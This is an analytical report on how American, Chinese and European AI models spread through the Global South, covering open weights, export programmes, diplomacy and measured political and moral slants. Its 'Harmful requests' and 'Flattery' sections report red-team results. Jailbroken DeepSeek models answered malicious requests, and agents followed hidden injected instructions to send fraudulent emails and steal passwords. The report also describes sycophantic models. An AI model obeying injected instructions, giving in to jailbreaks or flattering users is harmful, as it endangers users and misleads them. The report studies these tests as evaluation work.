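Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thinks the Fable shutdown made open weights more attractive to governments. Once they have the weights, "no one can take it away from them", he said, as quoted by Gardels in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. A government that keeps a copy of a good model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Ng also claimed that Africans use Chinese models far more than American ones, but he gave no figures, and the web-traffic data contradict him for chatbots.

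Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, agrees that nobody can recall a downloaded file but thinks countries still come to depend on a supplier for "the next release they don't have", because a model that was good last year falls behind. Sharma compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which gave China influence mainly because customers had to keep coming back to the same supplier. In this view, free weights attract users who will later need the developer's new versions, and perhaps its cloud and chips.

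Yu and colleagues' tests in African languages give a rough idea of how much a team would lose by missing a release. Qwen 3.5 did clearly better than the Qwen 3 model of the same size, an improvement that a team cut off after Qwen 3 would have missed. But further training, mostly on African text, improved the older model even more. For this kind of work, a team with good local data and a few rented chips could more than make up for one missed release. It probably couldn't make up for five, and further training won't turn a small model into a substitute for Mythos.

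How well a fallback model protects against a cutoff therefore depends on the task. A service that translates leaflets or answers farmers' questions can run on the same model for years. A security agency needs a model close to the best available, because attackers will be using one, and India's experience with Mythos suggests that a fallback model is a poor replacement for security work.

Sharma's argument is weaker as long as adopters can choose among several suppliers. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Sunbird could start its next model from Gemma, as it has before, or from one of Nvidia's open models. Sharma accepts this and calls the present dependence shallow because a ministry can still retrain on an American model within a few months. The dependence would become serious if most developers of open models stopped publishing them at around the same time, or if users had built so much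 around one family of models that switching would be impractical.

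## How do the United States, China and Europe promote their models abroad?

The US government helps American companies sell complete AI systems to foreign buyers. China relies on diplomacy, training and Huawei's salespeople. Europe has few popular models to promote and has more influence through its laws. These efforts may affect what ministries buy, but there is little sign that they change which chatbot people use.

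### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the programme's aims as advancing American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

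The department invited companies to form consortia that could together supply the whole AI stack, from hardware to applications. It received 78 applications between April and June 2026. Applicants didn't need a customer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Technology Export Proposals Being Accepted* explains that they were applying for a place on a "menu" of packages that American officials would show to foreign governments and companies.

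On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies on the department's published list, because several lead more than one consortium. They include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

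Salesforce, which sells business software, leads another consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs AI agents on Salesforce's own models and other companies' models. A ministry that bought this package would get the models along with the software.

The chosen consortia get introductions to foreign officials, faster reviews of export licences and priority when they apply for federal finance. IANS points out that none of this is an export contract. By early December, less than three weeks after the selection, there was no sign that anyone in the Global South had bought one of the 33 packages. A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular deal. They need to supply only the layers the customer wants, which may suit poorer countries better, since few of them need a whole stack at once.

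The largest recent American deal was with Qatar, a rich country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out an agreement to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, two thirds of them for data centres run by American companies. The department links the agreement to one that Trump made with Qatar in May 2025 and doesn't mention the 33 packages.

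### Would American companies make these sales anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued in June that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign economic policy. They worried that the programme would simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

The selection rules give this criticism some support. The legal news site Mondaq lists four criteria: compliance with the programme's requirements, contribution to the aims of Trump's order, national security, and cybersecurity. None of them covers whether a sale depends on government help. Microsoft and IBM have sold technology to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

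Government help could still make a difference in some places. Faster licensing might speed up chip sales to local companies in Brazil, which have needed a licence since November. It would rarely matter in Kenya, where American suppliers can generally ship chips without one. Kenyan buyers would gain more from cheap loans. Winter-Levy and Tawil will have been right if the packages go mostly to countries where Microsoft already has a large business.

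### The American case, and the money behind it

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made the American case at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that developing countries are falling behind and should adopt AI quickly in health care, education and farming instead of trying to make everything themselves. He said they could build on American technology and keep sensitive data within their borders. He also rejected global governance of AI because he thinks bureaucracy and central control would hold back its benefits.

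Kratsios announced that the Commerce Department would include partner countries' own AI companies in some packages. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would provide technical help, and the Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank for countries that struggle to adopt AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* says his references to sovereignty suggest that Washington may adapt its offer to local needs.

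But keeping data at home doesn't protect a country from losing access to a closed model, as happened with Fable 5 four months after the speech.

Most of the American money that has reached Africa pays for infrastructure. The Associated Press' *Trump administration lends $100M to US-owned cell phone network in Africa* (2026) reports that the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, lent $99.6 million to Africell, the continent's only American-owned mobile operator. Africell will use the money to buy American and European equipment for its network in Angola. The loan helps Africell avoid buying from Huawei but, as with Pakistan's Chinese-owned network, doesn't determine which chatbot customers use.

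Some of the larger figures should be read with caution. ChinaTechNews' *US beats China on Africa data centers and AI infrastructure deals* (2026), a copy of a Fox News article, describes a $6.2 billion agreement for an American company to build a data centre and hydropower plant in Lesotho. That is more than twice what Lesotho's economy produces in a year, so the project is best treated as a plan until construction is well under way.

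The State Department has also said it intends to put $250 million into a fund for the Pax Silica alliance. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine how much of this money the government has spent. India was the only lower- or middle-income country among the ten that signed the alliance's declaration on 15 November.

The United States has signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, but had no comparable AI partnership in Africa by June 2026, according to *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026). Munga wants Washington to sign its first African deal with Kenya, and warns that a delay could let Chinese technology become entrenched.

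### Chinese AI diplomacy

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later. It has 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa. Chatham House describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, although they include Russia. WAICO is meant to draft international rules and norms for AI, so joining doesn't commit a government to using Chinese models.

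At the launch, Xi Jinping promised to help developing countries build the skills to close the gap in AI, and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". Chinese policy also calls for AI to remain under human control. Chatham House says that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

China's most specific offer is about 5,000 training places, through cooperation centres linked to the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. These bodies have more than 70 member countries besides China, so each would get fewer than 70 places on average. The training could reach officials who write tenders and lecturers who teach programmers, but is far too small to affect the public's habits directly.

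In September 2026 China also proposed cooperation on open-source AI within BRICS. The offer requires little change from China, because Chinese companies already publish the weights of many models. But it may be hard to sustain. According to a Financial Times report that Chatham House cites, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models.

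China has pledged much more money for general development. At its 2024 summit with African governments, it promised $50 billion over three years. Munga reports that this includes a centre for cooperation on digital technology and twenty digital infrastructure projects, but AI is a small part of the total.

### What Huawei sells and teaches

Huawei makes telecoms equipment and AI chips and rents out cloud computing, so it can supply most layers of the AI stack itself. In May 2024 it opened a group of data centres in Cairo, where Egyptian organisations can rent computing power without sending their data abroad. It also announced an Arabic language model with 100 billion parameters. An Egyptian ministry that rents Huawei's servers therefore has ready access to a Chinese model, though it could also install Llama or Gemma on those servers.

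Huawei also trains far more people than Xi has promised to. In Pakistan, it has pledged to teach computing skills, including AI, to at least 200,000 young people. In Egypt and many other countries, it runs academies with universities, where students learn to operate its products and can earn its certificates. Employers can then hire engineers who already know Huawei's systems, which gives them a reason to keep buying those systems.

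It is less clear whether the training leads people to choose Chinese models. Much of it covers networks and cloud computing. The Urdu model Alif is built on an American model, and a Pakistani engineer with a Huawei certificate could still do the same.

### The Malaysian announcement

Malaysia's brief plan to run DeepSeek on Huawei chips shows how sensitive this hardware is. On 19 May 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend AI chips by 2026 for a national AI system. A local company, Skyvast, was to build it.

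Less than a week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the announcement as evidence that the full Chinese stack had arrived. The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

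Malaysians could still run DeepSeek on Nvidia chips after the retreat. The announcement caused trouble because it combined the model with Huawei's hardware and the government's endorsement.

### Why Europe supplies so little

Europe had an early lead in open-weight models through Mistral but lost it, and its share of new derivative models has fallen to 4%. One reason is that Mistral has raised far less money than its American rivals. Its 1.7 billion euro round in September 2025 was then exceptionally large for a European AI company, but OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round that March. Another reason is that no European company owns a phone operating system or a messaging app with WhatsApp's reach, so Mistral has to persuade people to look for its chatbot. Price doesn't explain the decline, since Mistral's prices in 2025 were close to Chinese ones.

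Mistral has concentrated on companies and governments that want to run models on their own machines. Most of its best-known customers are European, but Morocco's digital ministry has signed a memorandum of understanding with it, and a Singaporean government agency has worked with it on a model for the country's security services. In February 2025 Mistral released Saba, a model for Arabic and South Indian languages such as Tamil. Its presence in these markets is modest, and the Moroccan memorandum may lead to very little.

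Publicly funded European models are more open than most Chinese or American ones. Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published the means to reconstruct its training data. An agriculture ministry could therefore check whether that data included text about its country's soils, which it can't do with Qwen. EuroLLM covers the EU's official languages and eleven others, including Hindi and Arabic but no language from sub-Saharan Africa.

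European governments also finance AI and digital infrastructure in developing countries without requiring a European model. Munga mentions a British fund of 58 million euros for AI in the Global South and a partnership between Italy, India and Kenya. The EU's much larger Global Gateway programme supports undersea cables and data centres. In 2025 the EU also proposed packaging European technology for foreign buyers, much as the United States does.

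### Regulation as an export

European officials argue that people will use AI more readily if the law protects their safety and rights, and that a country shouldn't have to choose between depending on Washington or Beijing. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, sets stricter duties for riskier uses. It applies to any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based.

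The EU's AI Act can affect people outside Europe in two ways. An American developer may find it cheaper to follow one set of practices everywhere than to maintain a separate European version of its model. Other countries may also copy the law. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that similarly grades AI systems by risk. European rules could therefore shape how an American chatbot behaves in Brazil even if hardly anyone there uses European models such as Mistral's.

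Developing countries sometimes act before Europe does, though. Brazil acted against Meta's WhatsApp rules five months before the EU did. American officials also see European-style regulation as an obstacle to the fast adoption that Kratsios recommends.

### The United Arab Emirates as a supplier

The United Arab Emirates has money to invest and its own AI industry. In November 2025 it announced $1 billion for AI in Africa, which Munga describes as a fund for African start-ups. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the open-weight Falcon models. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 and Microsoft announced a $1 billion digital investment in Kenya, including a data centre powered by geothermal energy.

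An Emirati model can still depend on foreign technology. K2 Think, a reasoning model from MBZUAI and G42, uses Qwen as its base and runs on chips from the American company Cerebras. The Emirates also signed the Pax Silica declaration in November. The country can offer African governments another source of finance, but not yet independence from both the United States and China.

### Does promotion change what people use?

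Wang and Siler-Evans found that China engages more countries on AI than the United States does, and does so earlier and more often. They think this may matter for agreements between governments and for large corporate deals, but doubt that embassy activity influences ordinary users, who probably account for most chatbot traffic.

China had been building networks and signing technology agreements across Africa and Asia for years, but its chatbots gained a following abroad only after the release of DeepSeek's R1, which was free and had been in the news. Diplomacy may have helped adoption in countries with close ties to China, but some of those countries had little or no access to American services, which would also lead more people there to use DeepSeek.

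Popular models may also help a country's diplomacy. Chatham House argues that China's attempt to lead on AI governance would gain little support without models that people abroad already admire. On this view, Chinese diplomacy benefits more from Qwen and Kimi than it contributes to their adoption.

How much people trust a government is a poor predictor of whether they use its country's chatbots. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively.

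| | Trust it to regulate AI (median of 25 countries) | Share of chatbot website visits, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | At most 0.15% |
| United States | 37% | About 93% |
| China | 27% | About 6% |

Sixteen of the 25 countries Pew surveyed are rich, and nine belong to the EU, which probably raises the EU's score. Pew also asked about regulation rather than products, and people can trust the EU to write rules while preferring ChatGPT for homework. Even so, the EU is the most trusted of the three and has almost no share of the traffic, so improving a country's image is unlikely to win many users unless it also offers a product they want.

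In government purchases, a few officials decide for many people, so a subsidised loan or a nearby data centre could easily tip a tender. Bukele's agreement with xAI brought an American chatbot to Salvadoran pupils who had not sought one. The effect of such deals depends on what happens after they are signed. Brazil's government joined WAICO, but the federal agencies known to have adopted language models had already bought OpenAI's through Microsoft.

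## Do models from different countries express different values?

Chinese and American models differ most on subjects that Beijing censors and far less on general moral questions, where Chinese models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Differences in safety seem to depend more on the developer than on the country. A model's "values" here are the patterns in what it praises, criticises, leaves out or refuses to discuss.

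### How a country can shape a model

Models learn from text, and governments influence what text exists. Chinese censors have removed much of what people wrote online about protests, while official articles circulate widely, so any model trained on Chinese web pages learns from a good deal of official opinion. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, a difference that OpenAI and Anthropic presumably never intended.

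Post-training is more deliberate, because the developer writes rules for good answers, and people or other models use them to pick the better answer in each training pair. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes how China Media Project got Qwen 3 to write out the rules it was applying. The rules for questions about China included "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world", while those for questions about Kenya, Belgium or the United States called for neutral and objective answers. A model's account of its own rules isn't always accurate, but other tests of Qwen show the same contrast. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 avoids sensitive subjects in several languages, and that smaller models trained on its answers do too, so at least part of the cause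 must be in the weights.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models' output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes government approval as a condition for releasing any Chinese model, but the rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company could build a less restricted model for export, though using one model for both markets is cheaper.

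According to CEIAS, the technical standards behind these rules require a provider to submit 2,000 test questions before launch. Its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Companies probably write those harmless questions themselves, so a model can pass and still refuse many legitimate questions about politics. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the required registration.

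The United States has no comparable rule for public chatbots. On 23 July 2025, the day he ordered the AI exports programme, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote. It applies only to federal purchases, but a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions might change the one everybody uses. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) warns that neutrality rules in general are open to political abuse because neutrality is poorly defined.

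Finally, the company that hosts a model can add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's question or the model's answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own API. For some of them, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Lingua Sinica, a China Media Project publication, reports that Z.ai's model stopped reasoning when the conversation turned to the activist Ai Weiwei. People who run the weights on their own server avoid the host's filters, but not the effects of the training text and post-training.

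### Questions that Beijing considers sensitive

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o were current in 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

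The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of it. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the 2023 rules took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which may explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

Newer Chinese models refuse less but still often repeat official positions. Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of open-ended questions to current models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for Vals AI, an American company that tests models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and some criticised the Chinese government outright. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and cited the United Nations among its sources.

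Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the government favourably by Western liberal standards, or sides with state authority. Chinese and non-Chinese models overlap on this measure. Chinese models take the first six places in the main chart, which appears to rank models from most to least pro-China, but Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks below Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and a South Korean model ranks above several Chinese ones. Someone who doesn't share the liberal standard could accept the ranking but disagree about what it measures.

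The German developer Aleph Alpha reported harsher results. It tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that only 17–41% of their answers were balanced, according to the Czech site Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the result.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models on requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, another country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would mobilise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. Chinese social media censors have long treated calls to gather in much the same way.

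### Do these habits affect answers about other countries?

A user in Nairobi or Lima probably cares more about how a model discusses Kenya or Peru. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, India, Pakistan and Brazil, and analysed Taiwan separately. Claude then rated how far each answer strayed from the country in question towards official Chinese rhetoric.

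In English, just under 10% of the 5,760 answers drifted substantially. Answers about food, geography and education did not have this problem. On politically sensitive topics, however, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Beijing's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Kimi did so in 69% of its answers about how a country treats its political opposition. Whether the country was friendly to China made no difference.

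On the ten worst topics, the four models failed an average of 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's failure rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at roughly 14% in both languages. This is reassuring for the many African developers who build on Qwen, but Qwen failed 86% of the time when asked in English about other countries' Taiwan policy, more than any of the other models.

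CEIAS asked each question only once per language and included no American or European model, so the test can't show how often a non-Chinese model would bring up its own government's views. CEIAS also sent the questions through OpenRouter, which passes them to various hosting companies that may add their own instructions.

### The language of the question

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) is the clearest comparison of the effects of prompt language and model origin. Lim and Röttger took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and asked four models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them, using 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text by its stance. The table combines their categories for texts that mostly or entirely took one side.

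| Model | Favourable on China issues, in English | Favourable on China issues, in Chinese | Critical on US issues, in English | Critical on US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 11% | 31% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 12% | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | 16% | 38% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 13% | 39% | 19% | 30% |

In English, Qwen was hardly more favourable on China issues than the American models. GPT-4o-mini writing in Chinese was about twice as favourable as DeepSeek writing in English. Changing the language had a slightly larger effect than changing the model's country (0.066 against 0.056 on Lim and Röttger's measure of how far two sets of answers differ). The model's country mattered more on American issues, and language mattered more on Chinese ones.

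Pan and Xu found the opposite for refusals, where origin mattered much more than language. One possible explanation for the difference is that refusals come mainly from post-training and legal duties, which differ by country, while the slant of an ordinary essay comes more from training text, which developers share.

For much of the Global South, the results in English, Spanish, French and Arabic matter more than those in Chinese. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found that it agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Ozerov also found that most models were less favourable to China in Spanish and English than in Chinese.

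*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, tested the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots on about 30 topics and found almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Filters on the companies' own chatbots may be the reason, since they can block a subject in any language. None of these studies used Swahili, Hindi or Bengali, so it is unclear how Chinese models answer political questions in those languages.

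### Subjects sensitive in other countries

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 Western (American and European), Chinese and Russian models for censorship. They asked about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and counted both refusals and answers that left out or played down important facts. They found some censorship in all three groups, usually in one of these forms and rarely in both. It was mostly tailored to the developer's home audience, so the sensitive subjects differed between groups.

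American companies' restrictions have usually come from their own policies rather than from a licensing law. Lim and Röttger recall that in 2023, users found ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Their own tests show a subtler preference. American models were more favourable to American leadership and foreign policy than Chinese models were.

Foreign governments can also pressure American developers. In February 2024, an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the country's IT rules after Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The next month, Google restricted Gemini's answers about Indian elections. Google had announced a general plan to restrict election answers before the dispute, so the dispute may not have been the reason.

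There is much less evidence about European models. Ozerov's chart places Mistral Large 4 among the American models on questions about China, but that result doesn't show how the model handles subjects that are sensitive in France.

### Moral and cultural values

Early research suggested that Chinese models had Chinese values. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Gemini were more individualist, while ChatGLM-2 and Ernie were more collectivist. But the only people they compared the models with were 30 Chinese university students.

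*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used answers from far more people and reached a different result. Ten Chinese and ten American models answered 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or the death penalty can be justified, taken from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They also completed a questionnaire on moral concerns such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority. Each model answered 20 times in English and in Chinese, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a Chinese or American person. The study compared the models' answers with those of several thousand people in the two countries.

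All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity scores were 0.30 higher for Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On a moral questionnaire, a model's origin had no detectable effect on the gap. Asking in Chinese or assigning the model a Chinese identity narrowed the gap only slightly.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ. The study also had no participants from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. An answer closer to an American's than to a Chinese person's may still be far from what most people in Lagos or La Paz think. A country that replaces GPT with Qwen is therefore unlikely to get a model whose answers reflect local moral views.

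In late 2024, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in up to six languages, instead of giving the models questionnaires. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate how favourable the description was on a five-point scale. They also grouped the people by what each stood for, such as human rights, nationalisation or free markets.

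Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while Chinese models were relatively unfavourable to China's critics. Models from the Arab world differed most from the rest. In a comparison of Chinese models writing in Chinese with American models writing in English, the people the American models relatively favoured were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models relatively favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because that comparison changes both language and origin, it exaggerates the effect of origin alone.

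Models from the same country also differed. Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than Grok was. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those linked to central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at foreign users and Baidu at Chinese ones.

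The paper's title isn't fully supported by its evidence, because the study didn't investigate what caused the differences. The models it tested are all about two years old, but Ozerov's tests of current models also found a regional pattern and wide variation among Chinese models, at least on questions about China. Africans were underrepresented among the 3,991 people.

### Harmful requests

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email. DeepSeek's were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material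 they were reading. In the simulations, DeepSeek's agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. These narratives still appeared in only a small share of their answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the share at 5% for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

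The US government has a stake in CAISI's findings because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports and restricts China's access to chips. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Politics can therefore affect what CAISI tests and when it publishes. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, and it has also published results favourable to Chinese developers.

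CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the family that Curacel uses in Nigeria. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known hidden-instruction attacks worked on it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. The tests differ from those of 2025, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but GLM-5.2 was apparently much harder to misuse than DeepSeek's earlier models. Two developers in the same country can evidently put very different effort into safeguards.

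Moonshot's Kimi K3 did less well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks on software and a simulated company network. But the testers had switched off the extra protections on the closed American models to measure their full abilities, so the test doesn't show which country's models refuse more.

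Some of the difference between "Chinese" and "American" models comes from comparing open models with closed ones. An American company with a closed model can filter dangerous requests on its own servers, but anyone who downloads open weights can remove the safeguards, whichever country the model comes from.

Some refusals reflect political censorship rather than caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with material for influence campaigns. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, and for two Chinese developers, part of the reason was censorship, including blocks by the provider. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied with 83% of requests involving criticism of China and 70% of harmless ones. Ten of the 19 models treated criticism of China much like any other political subject.

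### Flattery

It is unclear whether flattery varies by country. In BrokenMath, a 2025 test that asks models to prove false theorems, GPT-5 went along with 29% of them and DeepSeek V3.1 with 70%. But a model that is weaker at mathematics will miss more of the errors, so the scores partly reflect mathematical ability. American models have also had serious problems with flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users' ideas excessively, including some dangerous ones.

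### Accuracy about different regions

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested whether Chinese and American models differ in how much they know about Africa, using Llama 4, Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3. The study asked 35,880 questions about national statistics, such as AI patents and laws, and counted a number as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. Only 27% of the answers were correct, and the models almost never responded that they didn't know.

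The developer's origin did not predict overall accuracy. The best and worst models were both Western. Mistral gave wrong figures 61% of the time and Llama 85%, while the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, did so 67% and 74% of the time. With only two models on each side, the test could easily miss a modest difference. The Chinese models were slightly more accurate about the Global South relative to the North, but that difference could well be chance.

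All four models answered questions about the Global South more accurately than questions about the North. Among continents, accuracy was highest for Africa, at 35%, compared with 24% for Europe. One likely reason is that the correct answer for many African countries is zero, for example when the question is how many AI laws a country has passed. Hung's questions therefore don't measure how well a model knows Kenyan history or Ghanaian farming.

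### Why the answers are hard to measure

Small changes in a test can alter its result. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when they were told they were working for a US company or were run inside software for coding agents. A Ugandan developer who tells a model that it serves Ugandan farmers may therefore get different answers from those in any published test.

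A weakness of questionnaires is that hardly anyone asks a chatbot to rate divorce from one to ten. A model may rate divorce as acceptable and still urge an unhappy wife to stay with her husband. Buyl and colleagues point out that models answer direct questions inconsistently and can favour an option because of its position in the list. Asking for descriptions or essays is closer to ordinary use, but researchers then need a way to judge the tone. Most of these studies used another model, which may have its own leanings.

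Chinese and American models are also less distinct than those labels suggest because they share training text. Developers everywhere use the English-language web, which is probably the main reason Chinese models answer moral questions as Americans do. Some of that text now comes from other models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as disclosing that some web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of that training. A Chinese model can therefore pick up an American company's idea of a good answer even if its developer did not intend it.

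### Where the country of origin makes a difference

The difference is large for subjects that Chinese law restricts, such as Taiwan, Tibet, the Tiananmen Square killings and criticism of party leaders. It is largest when users write in Chinese, and probably when they use the Chinese companies' own chatbots. Some Chinese models also use the Chinese government's phrasing when discussing the politics of unrelated countries. A Kenyan civics teacher would have good reason to avoid Kimi K2.5 for a lesson on opposition parties, but perhaps not Qwen.

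Chinese and American models differ little on general moral questions, and both lean towards American answers. Chinese models had weaker safeguards in the 2025 tests, but GLM-5.2 suggests that this depends on the developer and can change within a year. Differences in flattery and in knowledge about the Global South remain unproven. Nearly everything about political answers in African and South Asian languages is also unproven, and a single careful study could change the conclusions there.

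## Do those values reach the people who use the models?

Chinese political messaging probably reaches few people outside China through AI models. Further training often weakens it, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. American models could influence the writing of far more people, but the main evidence for that is one small experiment.

### How much survives fine-tuning

The clearest test of adapted models comes from Japan, where at least six companies have built on Qwen or DeepSeek. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese, covering subversion, separatism and damage to China's image. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute helped write.

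| Models | Number tested | Answers with a refusal or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese, adapted from Qwen | 4 | 11.7% |
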